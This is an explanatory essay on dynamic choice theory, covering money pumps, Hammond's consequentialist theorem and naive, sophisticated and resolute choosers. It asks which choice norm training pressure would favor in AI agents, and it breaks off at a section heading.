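# Which dynamic choice norm selection pressure would favor in trained AI agents

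## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what will follow. Much of it deals with a single choice, but dynamic choice theory deals with several in a row, with chance events and new information in between. Since the 1950s, theorists have disagreed about how an agent's plans should relate to its later decisions. An agent can pick the plan it now likes best and reconsider at every step, predict its own later decisions and plan around them, or settle on a plan and keep to it even when it would otherwise choose differently. Each of these is a dynamic choice norm, a rule for how an agent with given preferences chooses at each point of a sequence.

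One argument about advanced AI depends on which side of that disagreement is right. An agent maximizes expected utility if, roughly, it ranks options by the probability-weighted average of how much it values their outcomes. According to the argument, someone can exploit agents that don't do this by offering them a series of trades, each attractive by the agents' own preferences, that leaves them certain to be worse off. Training removes exploitable behavior because exploitable systems perform worse. The conclusion is that trained agents will maximize expected utility once they are capable enough.

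Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls the two premises "exploitability" and "avoidance", and rejects both. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a softer version: an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, so competition may select for agents that look like maximizers of some objective, whether or not anyone designed them that way.

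The exploitability premise is a claim about sequences of choices. A series of trades involves more than one choice, so whether an agent loses from the trades depends on both its preferences and its dynamic choice norm.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. To find its expected utility, give every outcome a number (its utility), multiply each utility by the outcome's probability, and add up the results:

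EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Lotteries provide a way to measure utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson imagine someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Utility need not be proportional to money, so maximizing expected utility is compatible with ordinary caution. Someone for whom the second and third million matter less than the first can turn down a coin toss for $3 million in favor of a certain $1 million and still be maximizing expected utility.

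John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Under *completeness*, the agent can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Under *transitivity*, an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. *Continuity* rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them. If the agent ranks A above B and B above C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people who balk at this when C is death would still cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill. *Independence*, which causes most of the trouble in dynamic choice, requires a preference between two lotteries to stay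 the same when both are mixed, at the same odds, with a third. The reasoning is that if the third lottery comes up, the agent gets the same thing whichever option it chose, so that possibility should not affect the choice.

An agent that meets all four behaves as if it had a utility function and always took the option with the highest expected utility. Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and the theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate anything.

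The usual defense of the axioms is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent, by its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a university dean in 1955 and a candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. The dean charges $20 a swap, so after three swaps the candidate holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. Gustafsson adds that a pump counts against an agent's rationality only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, since a rational agent can lose to someone better informed.

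Gustafsson uses money pumps that meet this condition to defend completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. In Bales's example, an agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of some outcome, and the same amount to escape a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on without end. This looks odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, and Bales concludes that the exploitability premise fails as stated. I think the gap can be repaired as Bales suggests, by adopting continuity as a simplifying assumption of the model.

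### An agent that breaks independence

Suppose an agent faces a chance event. With probability 1/3 it gets nothing and the matter ends. With probability 2/3 it reaches a choice between A, which is $1 million for sure, and B, which is a 1/2 chance of $3 million and otherwise nothing. A decision tree sets out such a problem in order, with an outcome at the end of each branch:

```
chance event
 ├─ 1/3 ── nothing
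 └─ 2/3 ── choice
            ├─ A: $1M for sure
            └─ B: 1/2 chance of $3M, otherwise nothing
```

The agent prefers A to B. Judged from the start of the tree, or *ex ante*, a plan to take A gives a 2/3 chance of $1 million, and a plan to take B gives a 1/3 chance of $3 million. Here the agent prefers the plan to take B. Many people would share both preferences. Once A is available, choosing B means giving up a certain $1 million and possibly getting nothing. From the start, the agent may end up with nothing under either plan, and the larger prize looks worth the extra risk.

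The following numbers are invented to illustrate the pattern. Suppose the agent values a gamble with a single prize at g(p) × u(prize), where p is the probability of winning and g(p) = p/(2 − p). Winning nothing has utility 0, winning $1 million has utility 1, and winning $3 million has utility 2.8.

| Prospect | p | g(p) | u(prize) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1M for sure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
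| B: 1/2 chance of $3M | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| Plan to take A, from the start | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Plan to take B, from the start | 1/3 | 1/5 | 2.8 | 0.56 |

The function g gives every chance short of certainty less weight than its probability. Going from a certain prize to a 1/2 chance cuts the weight to a third, and a prize worth 2.8 times as much doesn't make up for that. But going from a 2/3 chance to a 1/3 chance cuts the weight only to two fifths, so a prize worth 2.8 times as much does make up for it. (Any multiple between 2.5 and 3 would give the same reversal.) Serious theories of choice weight chances in a similar way. The philosopher Lara Buchak's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds to utilities and probabilities a "risk function" for how far an agent will trade chances of something good against risks of something bad. With one prize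 and a worthless alternative, her formula reduces to the product used here.

No expected utility maximizer can have both preferences, whatever its utilities. With nothing at 0, preferring A to B means that

u($1M) > ½ u($3M).

Multiply both sides by 2/3:

⅔ u($1M) > ⅓ u($3M).

So the agent must also prefer the plan to take A. With utilities of 1 and 2.8, an expected utility maximizer favors B both at the choice (1.4 against 1) and from the start (0.93 against 0.67). If $3 million were worth only 1.8 to it, it would favor A both times. The chance event scales the expected utility of both options by the same factor, and learning that the event went well divides that factor out. An updating expected utility maximizer, which at each choice maximizes expected utility given what it has learned so far, therefore sticks to its earlier plan in this tree.

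The pattern comes from a paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Yet the two choices differ only in 89 cases out of 100, where both options pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. By independence, those 89 cases should not affect which option a person prefers.

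Gustafsson traces the simpler version, with a 1/2 chance against a certainty, to a variation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Economists call it the common ratio effect because the probabilities in each pair have the same ratio. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, describe it as a well-attested violation of expected utility theory. In their own experiment, which used real money, people also violated "timing independence", the principle that it should not matter whether someone commits to a choice before the chance event or chooses afterwards.

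Expected utility theory can accommodate these choices if regret counts as part of the outcome. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than simply winning nothing, and if the two are different outcomes, the choices no longer violate independence. But Steele and Stefánsson note that the same move can explain away any violation. The prediction that an AI "will maximize expected utility" would then exclude no behavior. The agent in the tree therefore cares only about sums of money.

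### Three ways through the tree

A *naive chooser* picks the plan it now likes best without asking whether it will carry it out. At the start it compares 0.56 with 0.50 and plans to take B. If the chance event goes its way, it compares 1 with 0.93 and takes A. Its actual prospect from the start was therefore a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which it had ranked lower. Its preferences lack dynamic consistency, which is agreement between what an agent plans to do at a later point and what it prefers when it gets there.

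The agent's tastes have not changed, since the functions g and u stay fixed throughout the tree and only the probabilities change. Ulysses, the standard example in this literature, does change his tastes, because his wish to sail home gives way when he hears the sirens. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews both kinds of case and shows that any violation of independence can produce a reversal like the agent's in a suitable tree.

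A *sophisticated planner* predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan it will carry out. It uses backward induction, which solves the decision tree from the last choices back to the first. At the choice between A and B it would take A, so it would not carry out a plan to take B. It therefore plans to take A, and does. The value of this plan, judged from the start, is 0.50.

So far the sophisticated planner has done no better than the naive chooser, and an observer who saw only which option each took could not tell them apart. They behave differently if, before the chance event, somebody offers to bind the agent to B for a small fee, payable whatever happens. Suppose the fee lowers the value of that plan from 0.56 to 0.55. The sophisticated planner accepts, because 0.55 beats the 0.50 it would otherwise get. The naive chooser declines because it is confident that it will take B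 without paying, but it later takes A.

That fee is central to Gustafsson's money pump for independence. The planner has paid for a prospect it could have had for free by declining the offer and then choosing B. However the chance events turn out, it ends up one fee poorer than if it had followed that plan. Foresight does not protect the planner, because it foresees its own preference for A.

A cruder scheme exploits the naive chooser. The chooser starts out committed to A and pays a small fee to switch to B, which it prefers at the outset. If the chance event goes well, it pays another small fee to switch back to A. It ends with the prospect it began with, minus one fee, or two if the event went well.

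A *resolute chooser* adopts the plan that is best at the outset and keeps to it. It plans to take B and does so when it reaches the choice, although it would take A if it faced the same two options without a plan. It therefore gets the prospect worth 0.56. It doesn't need the offer to bind it, because it will keep to its plan anyway. If it starts out committed to A, it will pay the small fee to switch to B but won't pay to switch back, so the fee gets it a prospect it prefers to the one it began with. Neither scheme makes it pay for something it could have had for free.

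The resolute chooser gives up separability, the principle that choice at a point in a tree depends only on what still lies ahead. At the choice, it faces $1 million or a coin toss for $3 million. If there had been no earlier chance event, it would face the same prospects and take the million. The only difference is a 1/3 risk that has already passed. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that it makes sense to choose against one's preferences to honor a plan. If an agent cares about keeping commitments, they argue, that concern belongs in its description of the outcomes, and so in its preferences. Much of the theory of dynamic choice is about whether rational choice must satisfy separability, which matters mainly because of Peter Hammond's theorem that separability and dynamic consistency together lead to expected utility.

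All three agents score gambles the same way. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that how to score a gamble and how choices at different times should fit together are separate questions, though the answers constrain each other. The post also distinguishes the resolute chooser, which keeps to an earlier plan, from an *updateless* agent, which chooses a whole policy from a standpoint before any observation. The two can act alike in some decision trees.

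### Rational agents and trained agents

Gustafsson asks whether breaking an axiom is irrational, but the argument about AI depends on what training will produce. Bales distinguishes the two questions and warns that results about rationality may rest on assumptions that are false of AI systems. For example, the money pumps work on an agent that knows every offer in advance and reasons backward from the last one. A perfectly rational agent may well do this, but whether a trained agent does is an empirical question.

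Training acts directly on an agent's policy, the mapping from what the agent observes to the probabilities of its actions, and only indirectly on norms. In the tree above, without the extra offers, the policy is just the probability that the agent takes A if it reaches the choice. Selection pressure is the tendency of training, or of choosing among trained models, to make some behavior more common because it goes with higher scores. It can favor a norm only to the extent that agents that follow the norm behave in ways that score better. A numerical score also does not settle what the agent will value. Levine notes that in reinforcement learning, the main technique for training agents, the objective is written explicitly as a reward function, but that trained agents often do not adopt this function as their own utility, especially in conditions unlike those of training.

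Bales accepts that there is some pressure against exploitable behavior, because developers work to make systems more capable, less capable systems drop out, and AI helps to improve its successors. He doubts that this pressure is enough to eliminate such behavior. Company boards face strong competition, yet they decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Bales himself calls this suggestive at most, and a board is not much like a trained network. In his better argument, he weighs the benefits of immunity to money pumps against the computation and effort it requires. Immunity is useful only if somebody is likely to run a pump, which takes knowledge of the agent's preferences and the means to make the offers. Real-life exploitation mostly works through lies, threats and better information, and satisfying the axioms does not protect an agent against those.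 Exact expected utility maximization over a detailed picture of the world is also computationally intractable, and pursuing it takes effort away from developing other abilities.

He is left with the weaker claim that training will push AI systems to resist exploitation, mainly in situations that they are likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. That is plausible, but it does not establish his conclusion. A resolute chooser violates independence, yet neither scheme in the tree exploits it, so training could remove every exploitable pattern of behavior without removing resolute choice. Gustafsson argues that resolute choice is not a rational way out of a money pump. If he is right, his argument shows how an agent ought to choose, but it leaves open whether training would select against resolute choosers.

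## Hammond's case for expected utility maximizers that update

The economist Peter Hammond defends expected utility without relying on an exploiter. He thinks money pumps establish too little. In *Rationality in Economics*, he points out that an agent may be willing to pay less as it gets poorer, so a pump may stop working after a few rounds. Pumps also rely on choices between two options, and don't explain how an agent should choose from a longer menu. Hammond set conditions on how an agent behaves across different decision trees. In 1988 he proved that these conditions imply independence and, with some additions, that the agent maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule.

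The project grew out of earlier work on changing tastes. In a 1976 paper on naive and sophisticated choosers, Hammond found that, under certain assumptions, neither acts on a single preference relation unless the two behave identically. The paper's abstract appears in *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, the University of Warwick's list of his papers.

### The three premises

Hammond starts from behavior and derives preferences from it. A behavior rule names the acceptable moves at each choice point of a tree. It may accept several moves, and it always accepts at least one. Each tree has a *feasible set*, which contains every probability distribution over outcomes that the agent could bring about by some plan. Its *choice set* contains the distributions that the agent can bring about by making only acceptable moves. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian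 Ethics*, states the 1988 premises as follows:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule covers every choice point of every finite decision tree whose outcomes come from a given set.
- *Consistency in subtrees*: if what lies ahead of some point is treated as a tree in its own right, the rule accepts the same moves in it as in the full tree.
- *Consequentialism*: two trees with the same feasible set have the same choice set.

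Let β(T, n) be the set of moves the rule allows at point n of tree T, and let T(n) be the subtree that starts at n. Consistency requires β(T(n), n′) = β(T, n′) at every choice point n′ of the subtree. Let F(T) be the feasible set and Φ(T) the choice set. Consequentialism requires Φ(T) = Φ(T′) whenever F(T) = F(T′).

Consistency in subtrees amounts to separability. Hammond often calls it "dynamic consistency", which is confusing because the condition concerns only what the agent does, not whether it does what it planned. Even a naive chooser satisfies the condition, since at each point it behaves as it would if the tree began there. Hammond calls the condition "almost tautological". Once the agent has reached a point, the subtree is the only problem it still faces, and he thinks an earlier recommendation is not itself a reason to act.

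Consequentialism is the more demanding premise. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), observes that it makes an agent's choice at the start of a tree match its choice from a plain list of the plans that the tree allows. This is where agreement between plans and later behavior enters the argument. The premise also makes the timing of chance events irrelevant. A 2/3 chance followed by a 1/2 chance counts as a 1/3 chance, whether the agent learns the result in two steps or one. (Some other writers use "consequentialism" to mean separability.)

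### From two trees to independence

Hammond first shows that the agent has a preference ordering. The agent weakly prefers x to y if it accepts x when x and y are the only options. Suppose it accepts a from a longer menu that includes b. Hammond builds a two-stage tree with the same menu. At the first stage the agent either takes one of the other options or moves on, and at the second it chooses between a and b. By consequentialism, a must be an acceptable result of this tree, so the agent must be willing to move on and then take a. By consistency, it would also accept a if a and b were the only options. If it would accept b in that case as well, then b is an acceptable result of the two-stage tree, and therefore of the original menu. The agent's choices between pairs therefore determine what it accepts from any menu.

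Transitivity follows. Suppose the agent weakly prefers a to b and b to c, and is offered all three. If it accepts c, it must also accept b, and if it accepts b, it must also accept a. It has to accept at least one of the three, so it accepts a. So it weakly prefers a to c.

Independence comes from comparing two trees. Let A again be $1 million for sure and B a 1/2 chance of $3 million.

```
Tree 1: chance moves first

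chance event
 ├─ 1/3 ── nothing
 └─ 2/3 ── choice
            ├─ A
            └─ B

Tree 2: the agent chooses first

choice
 ├─ 2/3 chance of A, otherwise nothing
 └─ 2/3 chance of B, otherwise nothing
```

The feasible set is the same in both trees, a 2/3 chance of A or a 2/3 chance of B, so by consequentialism the agent must accept the same prospects in both. In Tree 1 it gets the 2/3 chance of A exactly when it takes A at the choice point. By consistency, it takes A there exactly when it would take A in a tree that contained only that choice. So it accepts A over B if and only if it accepts the 2/3 chance of A over the 2/3 chance of B.

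Nothing in the reasoning depends on these prizes or odds. For any lotteries x, y and z, and any probability α above 0 and below 1,

x ≽ y if and only if αx + (1 − α)z ≽ αy + (1 − α)z,

where ≽ means "is weakly preferred to". This is the independence axiom.

The agent that values gambles at g(p) × u(prize) prefers A when the choice stands alone and the 2/3 chance of B in Tree 2, so it must violate a premise in Tree 1. If it takes A, as the naive chooser and the sophisticated planner do, the two trees lead to different results and it violates consequentialism. If it takes B, as the resolute chooser does, it violates consistency, because it would take A if the same choice stood alone.

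The proof requires α to be above zero. If trees could contain branches with zero probability, the two mixtures could be the same lottery, and the agent would then have to be indifferent between x and y, whatever they were. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond therefore calls the domain "almost" unrestricted, since it excludes such branches. Excluding them does little harm when there is only one agent. In game theory, however, a player needs to know what would follow a move that nobody is expected to make, so Hammond uses infinitesimal probabilities for such cases.

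### Continuity, states and updating

The three premises don't yet imply a utility function. An agent could rank options over three outcomes by the probability of the best outcome, and use the probability of the second best only to break ties. This agent satisfies all three premises, but it would give up any chance of the second-best outcome for the slightest increase in the chance of the best, and no finite utilities can represent that preference.

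Hammond excludes such agents with a fourth premise, continuity. If a move stays acceptable as the probabilities at a tree's chance points approach some limit, and the rest of the tree is fixed, the move must also be acceptable at the limit. The agent just described violates this premise. Suppose its first option is an even chance of the best and second-best outcomes, and its second is a 51% chance of the best and a 49% chance of the worst. It takes the second option, and still does so when the 51% falls to 50.1% or 50.01%, but at exactly 50% it accepts only the first. An agent that satisfies all four premises maximizes the expected value of some utility function, whose zero point and unit are arbitrary.

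Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published a plain-language account of the 1988 theorems, written by an AI model. Hammond called the account "a very good summary". It describes continuity as meaning that a small change in the odds can't abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable. This is too strong, because an agent that is indifferent between two gambles accepts both, and even the smallest change in the odds can make one of them unacceptable.

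To extend the argument to cases where the probabilities aren't known, Hammond adds points to the tree at which the agent learns something about the state of the world, with no probabilities attached. Comparing trees as above then yields a version of the *sure-thing principle*. If two plans differ only in what they give if some event occurs, the agent's preference between the plans must match its preference between those two prospects once it has learned that the event has occurred.

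This alone does not give the agent beliefs about which states are likely. In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond constructs an agent that faces two states with unknown odds and ranks outcomes a, b and c in that order in both. It would rather have a in the first state and b in the second than the reverse, as if the first state were more likely. But it would also rather have c in the first state and b in the second than the reverse, as if the second were more likely. Its behavior satisfies the three premises but reveals no ranking of the states by probability.

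Two further things are needed: lotteries with known odds, which serve as a measuring scale, and state-independence, which requires the agent to rank those lotteries the same way in every state. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, shows how they separate probability from utility. With continuity, but before state-independence, an agent values a plan by adding up a number v(s, y) for each state s and the outcome y that the plan gives there. If these numbers vary twice as much in wet weather as in dry, the agent may think rain twice as likely, or it may care twice as much about what it gets when it rains. Nothing in its behavior distinguishes the two. State-independence requires that

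v(s, y) = αₛ + ρₛu(y),

with a single utility function u for all states, a positive weight ρₛ for each state, and a constant αₛ that makes no difference to choice. The probability of a state is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

Bayesian updating follows without another premise. Suppose a machine may have no fault, a minor fault or a major fault, and the agent gives these states weights of 6, 3 and 1, so their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the agent then learns that there is a fault, the probabilities of a minor and a major fault become 3/4 and 1/4, as Bayes's rule requires. The agent can't use a different ratio because, by the sure-thing principle, its preferences after the news must match its earlier preferences between plans that differed only in the fault states, and those earlier preferences already fixed the ratio at three to one.

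State-independence is a strong condition when one state is the agent's own death. Hammond's 2022 version allows different outcomes to be available in different states, but the agent must still rank them all by one standard.

### Avoiding predictable regret

In the 2022 paper, Hammond also gives the theorem a new motivation, taken from an example by the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference looks trifling next to the price of the car. Then he realizes that he would not spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car, so buying the radio would be a mistake that he could have recognized beforehand.

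Hammond calls this a predictably regrettable consequence. The term excludes bad luck, so an agent that loses a well-judged gamble has nothing to regret in this sense. It also excludes the feeling of regret, which belongs in the description of an outcome if it matters to the agent.

The formal definition begins with comparisons between pairs of prospects, with one set for each event the agent might learn. Each comparison specifies which prospect, if either, would be regrettable to choose over the other. The comparisons are *prerational* if some behavior rule, at every point of every finite tree, leads to exactly those feasible prospects that are not regrettable. Hammond proves that the comparisons are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and the sure-thing principle. If each state also has at least three outcomes that the agent ranks differently,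 then prerationality with continuity and state-independence is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with Bayesian updating. Every state then has a positive probability, so the agent never has to update on an event it considered impossible.

In Tree 1, an agent that prefers A to B but prefers a 2/3 chance of B to a 2/3 chance of A can't avoid regret. Choosing A is regrettable by its preferences at the start, when a 2/3 chance of B was available, and choosing B is regrettable by its preferences at the choice point, where A is available.

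A resolute chooser would deny the second half of this. It would argue that taking B completes the best plan and so is not a mistake. Hammond's framework rules out this reply because the agent makes a new plan for the remaining subtree at each point, and its behavior consists of the first steps of these successive plans. He notes that behavior is then dynamically consistent "by construction". Separability is now part of the definitions instead of a premise, which gives someone who rejected it in 1988 no new reason to accept it. In the 1992 paper Hammond does allow for resolutions, but only as part of the outcomes. If it matters whether the agent keeps its word, a branch where it does should end in a different outcome from a branch where it doesn't.

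Hammond was responding to the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who proposed calling behavior irrational if the agent would want to change it after seeing an analysis of its choices. An agent that has studied both trees may stand by its preferences in each, and by Gilboa's test it would not be irrational. Hammond applies the word "regrettable" to outcomes, not to axioms, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent minds violating the independence axiom, but the agent's considered judgment of its own choices also no longer counts.

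### The cost of breaking independence

An agent that violates consequentialism behaves differently in trees that offer the same prospects. This need not harm the agent, but Hammond describes a case where it does. In that case, the agent can take money that it values at 0.53 at the start of Tree 1 instead of continuing. The naive chooser refuses because it expects to carry out a plan worth 0.56, but it ends up with one worth 0.50. The sophisticated planner takes the money, though it would have done better if it could have committed itself to B.

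Gustafsson turns this shortfall into a certain loss by making the alternative a slightly worse copy of the plan to take B. The agent starts with a 2/3 chance of B and knows that two offers are coming. The first, made before the chance event, would bind it to B for a small fee. If it declines and the event goes well, the second lets it swap B for A for free. The agent foresees that it would swap, so it pays the fee, though it could have kept the same chance of B without paying by declining both offers.

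The argument depends on several assumptions. The central ones are:

- *Separability*: at the second offer, only what lies ahead matters. Gustafsson argues for this separately, against resolute choice.
- *Backward induction at reachable points*: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally.
- *Unexploitability*: a rational agent that knows the whole series of offers doesn't pay for something it could have kept for free.

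Gustafsson also assumes that if an agent strictly prefers one prospect to another, it would still prefer the first after paying some small enough fee for it. Two further assumptions are that the series of offers is possible, and that preferences that would lead to exploitation in a possible situation are irrational even if that situation never arises. The last assumption makes sense in a theory of rationality, but it has no obvious counterpart in an argument about training.

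The restriction on backward induction answers the well-known objection that an agent that could have reached its current position only by an irrational choice may have good reason to distrust its later choices too. Gustafsson's pump avoids this problem because the agent accepts the first offer and then has no more choices to make. If declining the first offer were rational, the agent would expect to choose rationally at the second offer, and so to take A. Declining would then leave it with the worse prospect, so declining is irrational.

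This pump works only against strict reversals, in which the agent prefers A to B but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A. Expected utility theory requires a stronger form of independence, under which an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer the mixture with A. An agent could violate this by being indifferent between the mixtures. Gustafsson handles that case by making A slightly worse, though still better than B. The agent then prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with the worsened A, so the reversal is strict. This step needs transitivity and the principle that making one possible prize worse makes the whole gamble worse. It fails if the agent neither prefers one of the original mixtures nor is indifferent between them. Gustafsson rules this out by appealing to completeness, which he defends with a separate money pump.

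The original Allais preferences need a different money pump, since a person can hold them without a preference between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. In Gustafsson's, a fair coin decides which of Allais's two choices the agent will face. In each case the agent starts with the lottery it likes less and would pay two small fees to swap it for the other. Before the toss, its chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. Swapping whichever way the coin lands leaves these chances unchanged and costs two fees. The agent foresees this and pays one fee at the start to cancel the later offers, though it could have kept the same chances for free by declining them. For this result, Gustafsson has to assume that the same chances of the same prizes are worse with two fees than with one, and Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle.

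Hammond adds continuity as a premise instead of deriving it. Gustafsson gives a weaker argument for continuity, which relies on completeness, transitivity and independence and falls just short of a money pump. An agent that gives absolute priority to avoiding some disaster, and considers other goods only to break ties, can therefore satisfy Hammond's first three premises and avoid a strict money pump without being an expected utility maximizer.

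### How much the theorem establishes

Completeness follows from how Hammond sets up his framework. The agent's rule must accept at least one option from every pair, and Hammond defines accepting an option as weakly preferring it to the other, so the agent always weakly prefers at least one of the two. If it accepts both, he counts it as indifferent, even though it might have accepted both because it can't compare them. A commenter on *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* objected, and Grilo agreed, that the result shows that behavior can be represented as complete but leaves open whether an agent that is comparing its options should have complete preferences.

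The objection is right about the definition, but the premises still constrain agents that can't compare some options. In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond considers a society of two people that prefers one option to another only if both people do. Both rank a above c and b above d, and they disagree about every other pair. If all four options are available at once, the society rejects c and d. Now suppose it first chooses between two branches, one leading to a choice between a and d, the other to a choice between b and c. If it takes the first branch, b is no longer available and the two people disagree about a and d, so the society may choose d, although it could have had b. Its choice set therefore differs between two trees with the same feasible set, which violates consequentialism.

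The society could avoid d by remembering that it passed up b. Hammond objects that it would then have to ask whether it had passed up something even better before the tree began, so the tree would no longer describe its whole problem. This is a fair worry about how much history has to count, but it doesn't show that remembering is a mistake. So for predictions about AI, whether trained agents will satisfy consequentialism and consistency matters more than the distinction between having complete preferences and behaving as if one had them.

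The unrestricted domain is also a strong assumption. Hammond defends it by arguing that a complete theory should cover every possible problem, including hypothetical ones. His proofs depend on it because he constructs whatever trees he needs. Consequentialism compares behavior in different trees, and the proof of independence used three: Tree 1, Tree 2 and the bare choice between A and B. An agent that only ever meets Tree 1 can take either option there without violating any premise. Training exposes a policy to a limited range of situations, and the theorem doesn't apply to choices the policy never has to make.

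The domain also conflicts with Hammond's usual answer to counterexamples. If an agent seems to care about something besides outcomes, such as a past risk or a promise, Hammond proposes to count that thing as part of the outcome. He concedes that consequentialism is then a tautology until somebody specifies which outcomes count. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* describes a similar case where a player's preferences depend on what an opponent would have done in parts of the game that play never reached. The player counts as a consequentialist if the consequences include those unrealized actions.

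Suppose that one of the outcomes is "winning nothing after turning down a sure million". An unrestricted domain has to include trees in which the agent reaches this outcome without ever having been offered a million, which is impossible. If outcomes are narrow, all the trees in the proof can exist, but the agent may have reasons to violate consequentialism. If outcomes are broad enough to include those reasons, some of the trees can't exist, and independence in terms of money doesn't follow.

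Hammond acknowledges that behavior can satisfy the premises while maximizing what he calls "a very unreasonable preference ordering". He also suspects that rationality understood as consistency is too demanding to be of much practical use, even as an ideal.

### What each rival gives up

Each of the main alternatives to an updating expected utility maximizer rejects a particular part of these arguments.

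| Agent | Premise of Hammond's that it rejects | Response to Gustafsson's pump |
|---|---|---|
| Naive chooser | Consequentialism | Doesn't use backward induction |
| Sophisticated planner that violates independence | Consequentialism | Pays the fee, and rejects unexploitability as a test of its preferences |
| Resolute chooser | Consistency in subtrees | Rejects separability |
| Agent whose preferences remember past risks | Consistency in subtrees | Rejects separability |
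| Agent with incomplete preferences | Consequentialism, or consistency if it remembers the options it passed up | Rejects completeness, which the stronger form of independence needs |
| Agent that gives one outcome absolute priority | Continuity | Can satisfy independence, so the pump doesn't apply |

The resolute chooser and Mark Machina's agent, which remembers past risks, reject the same premise for different reasons. The resolute chooser takes B because it planned to. Machina's agent prefers B when it reaches the choice because it still takes into account the 1/3 chance of nothing that it has already survived. The sophisticated planner can't rely on a binding plan or a memory of past risks. It will pay the fee, as Gustafsson predicts, so its defenders have to argue that paying is reasonable given what it knows about its own later choice.

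## The case for sophisticated planners

At the start of a decision tree, an agent can choose only its first move and predict its later ones. Defenders of sophisticated choice conclude that the agent should treat its later choices as facts to plan around, much as it treats the odds of a chance event. If the agent now prefers B but knows that it will take A when the time comes, planning to take B won't change that, and it may be worth paying a small fee to guarantee B.

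### From saving to gambling

This view comes from the economics of saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who gives less weight to pleasures the further off they are. Suppose the weights are 1 for now, 0.6 for next year and 0.5 for the year after. Today the consumer values 10 units of enjoyment next year at 6 and 15 units the year after at 7.5, and so plans to wait for the 15. A year later the same two options are worth 10 and 9, so the consumer takes the 10 units instead. Strotz showed that plans are generally safe from this kind of reversal only if each extra year cuts the weight by the same proportion. Discounting at a constant rate therefore keeps plans consistent over time, roughly as independence keeps them consistent under risk.

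Strotz described two sensible responses. Under *precommitment*, the consumer closes off later options or arranges a penalty for taking them. Under *consistent planning*, the consumer picks the best of the plans they will actually follow. Strotz thought people always prefer precommitment when it is available and they face no uncertainty, and will even pay for it. He pointed to Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, and to his own decision to spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought people don't precommit more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they also pay to keep options open.

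The economists Robert Pollak and Peter Hammond later called consistent planning "sophisticated" choice. In Hammond's example from 1976, which Lotito retells, someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but would rather abstain than become an addict. Once addicted, they will prefer to continue. A naive chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated planner foresees that it won't stop and so abstains. Lotito notes that Hammond still counted both ways of choosing as incoherent when tastes reverse.

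Other theorists applied the idea to risky choice, but few defended exactly the agent at issue here, which violates independence and plans around the consequences. The philosopher Isaac Levi gave up the requirement that an agent can rank all its options. Teddy Seidenfeld, also a philosopher, agreed that a plan the agent would abandon isn't available to it, but he argued that giving up independence leads to incoherence even with foresight. Rabinowicz defended sophisticated planners against that charge in a Swedish paper, *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* (1995). He himself preferred "wise choice", which he proposed in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) and which combines foresight with some readiness to adjust one's preferences to a plan. The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra came closer to defending the agent at issue, with a model of agents that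 violate independence but always carry out their plans.

### What the planner gives up

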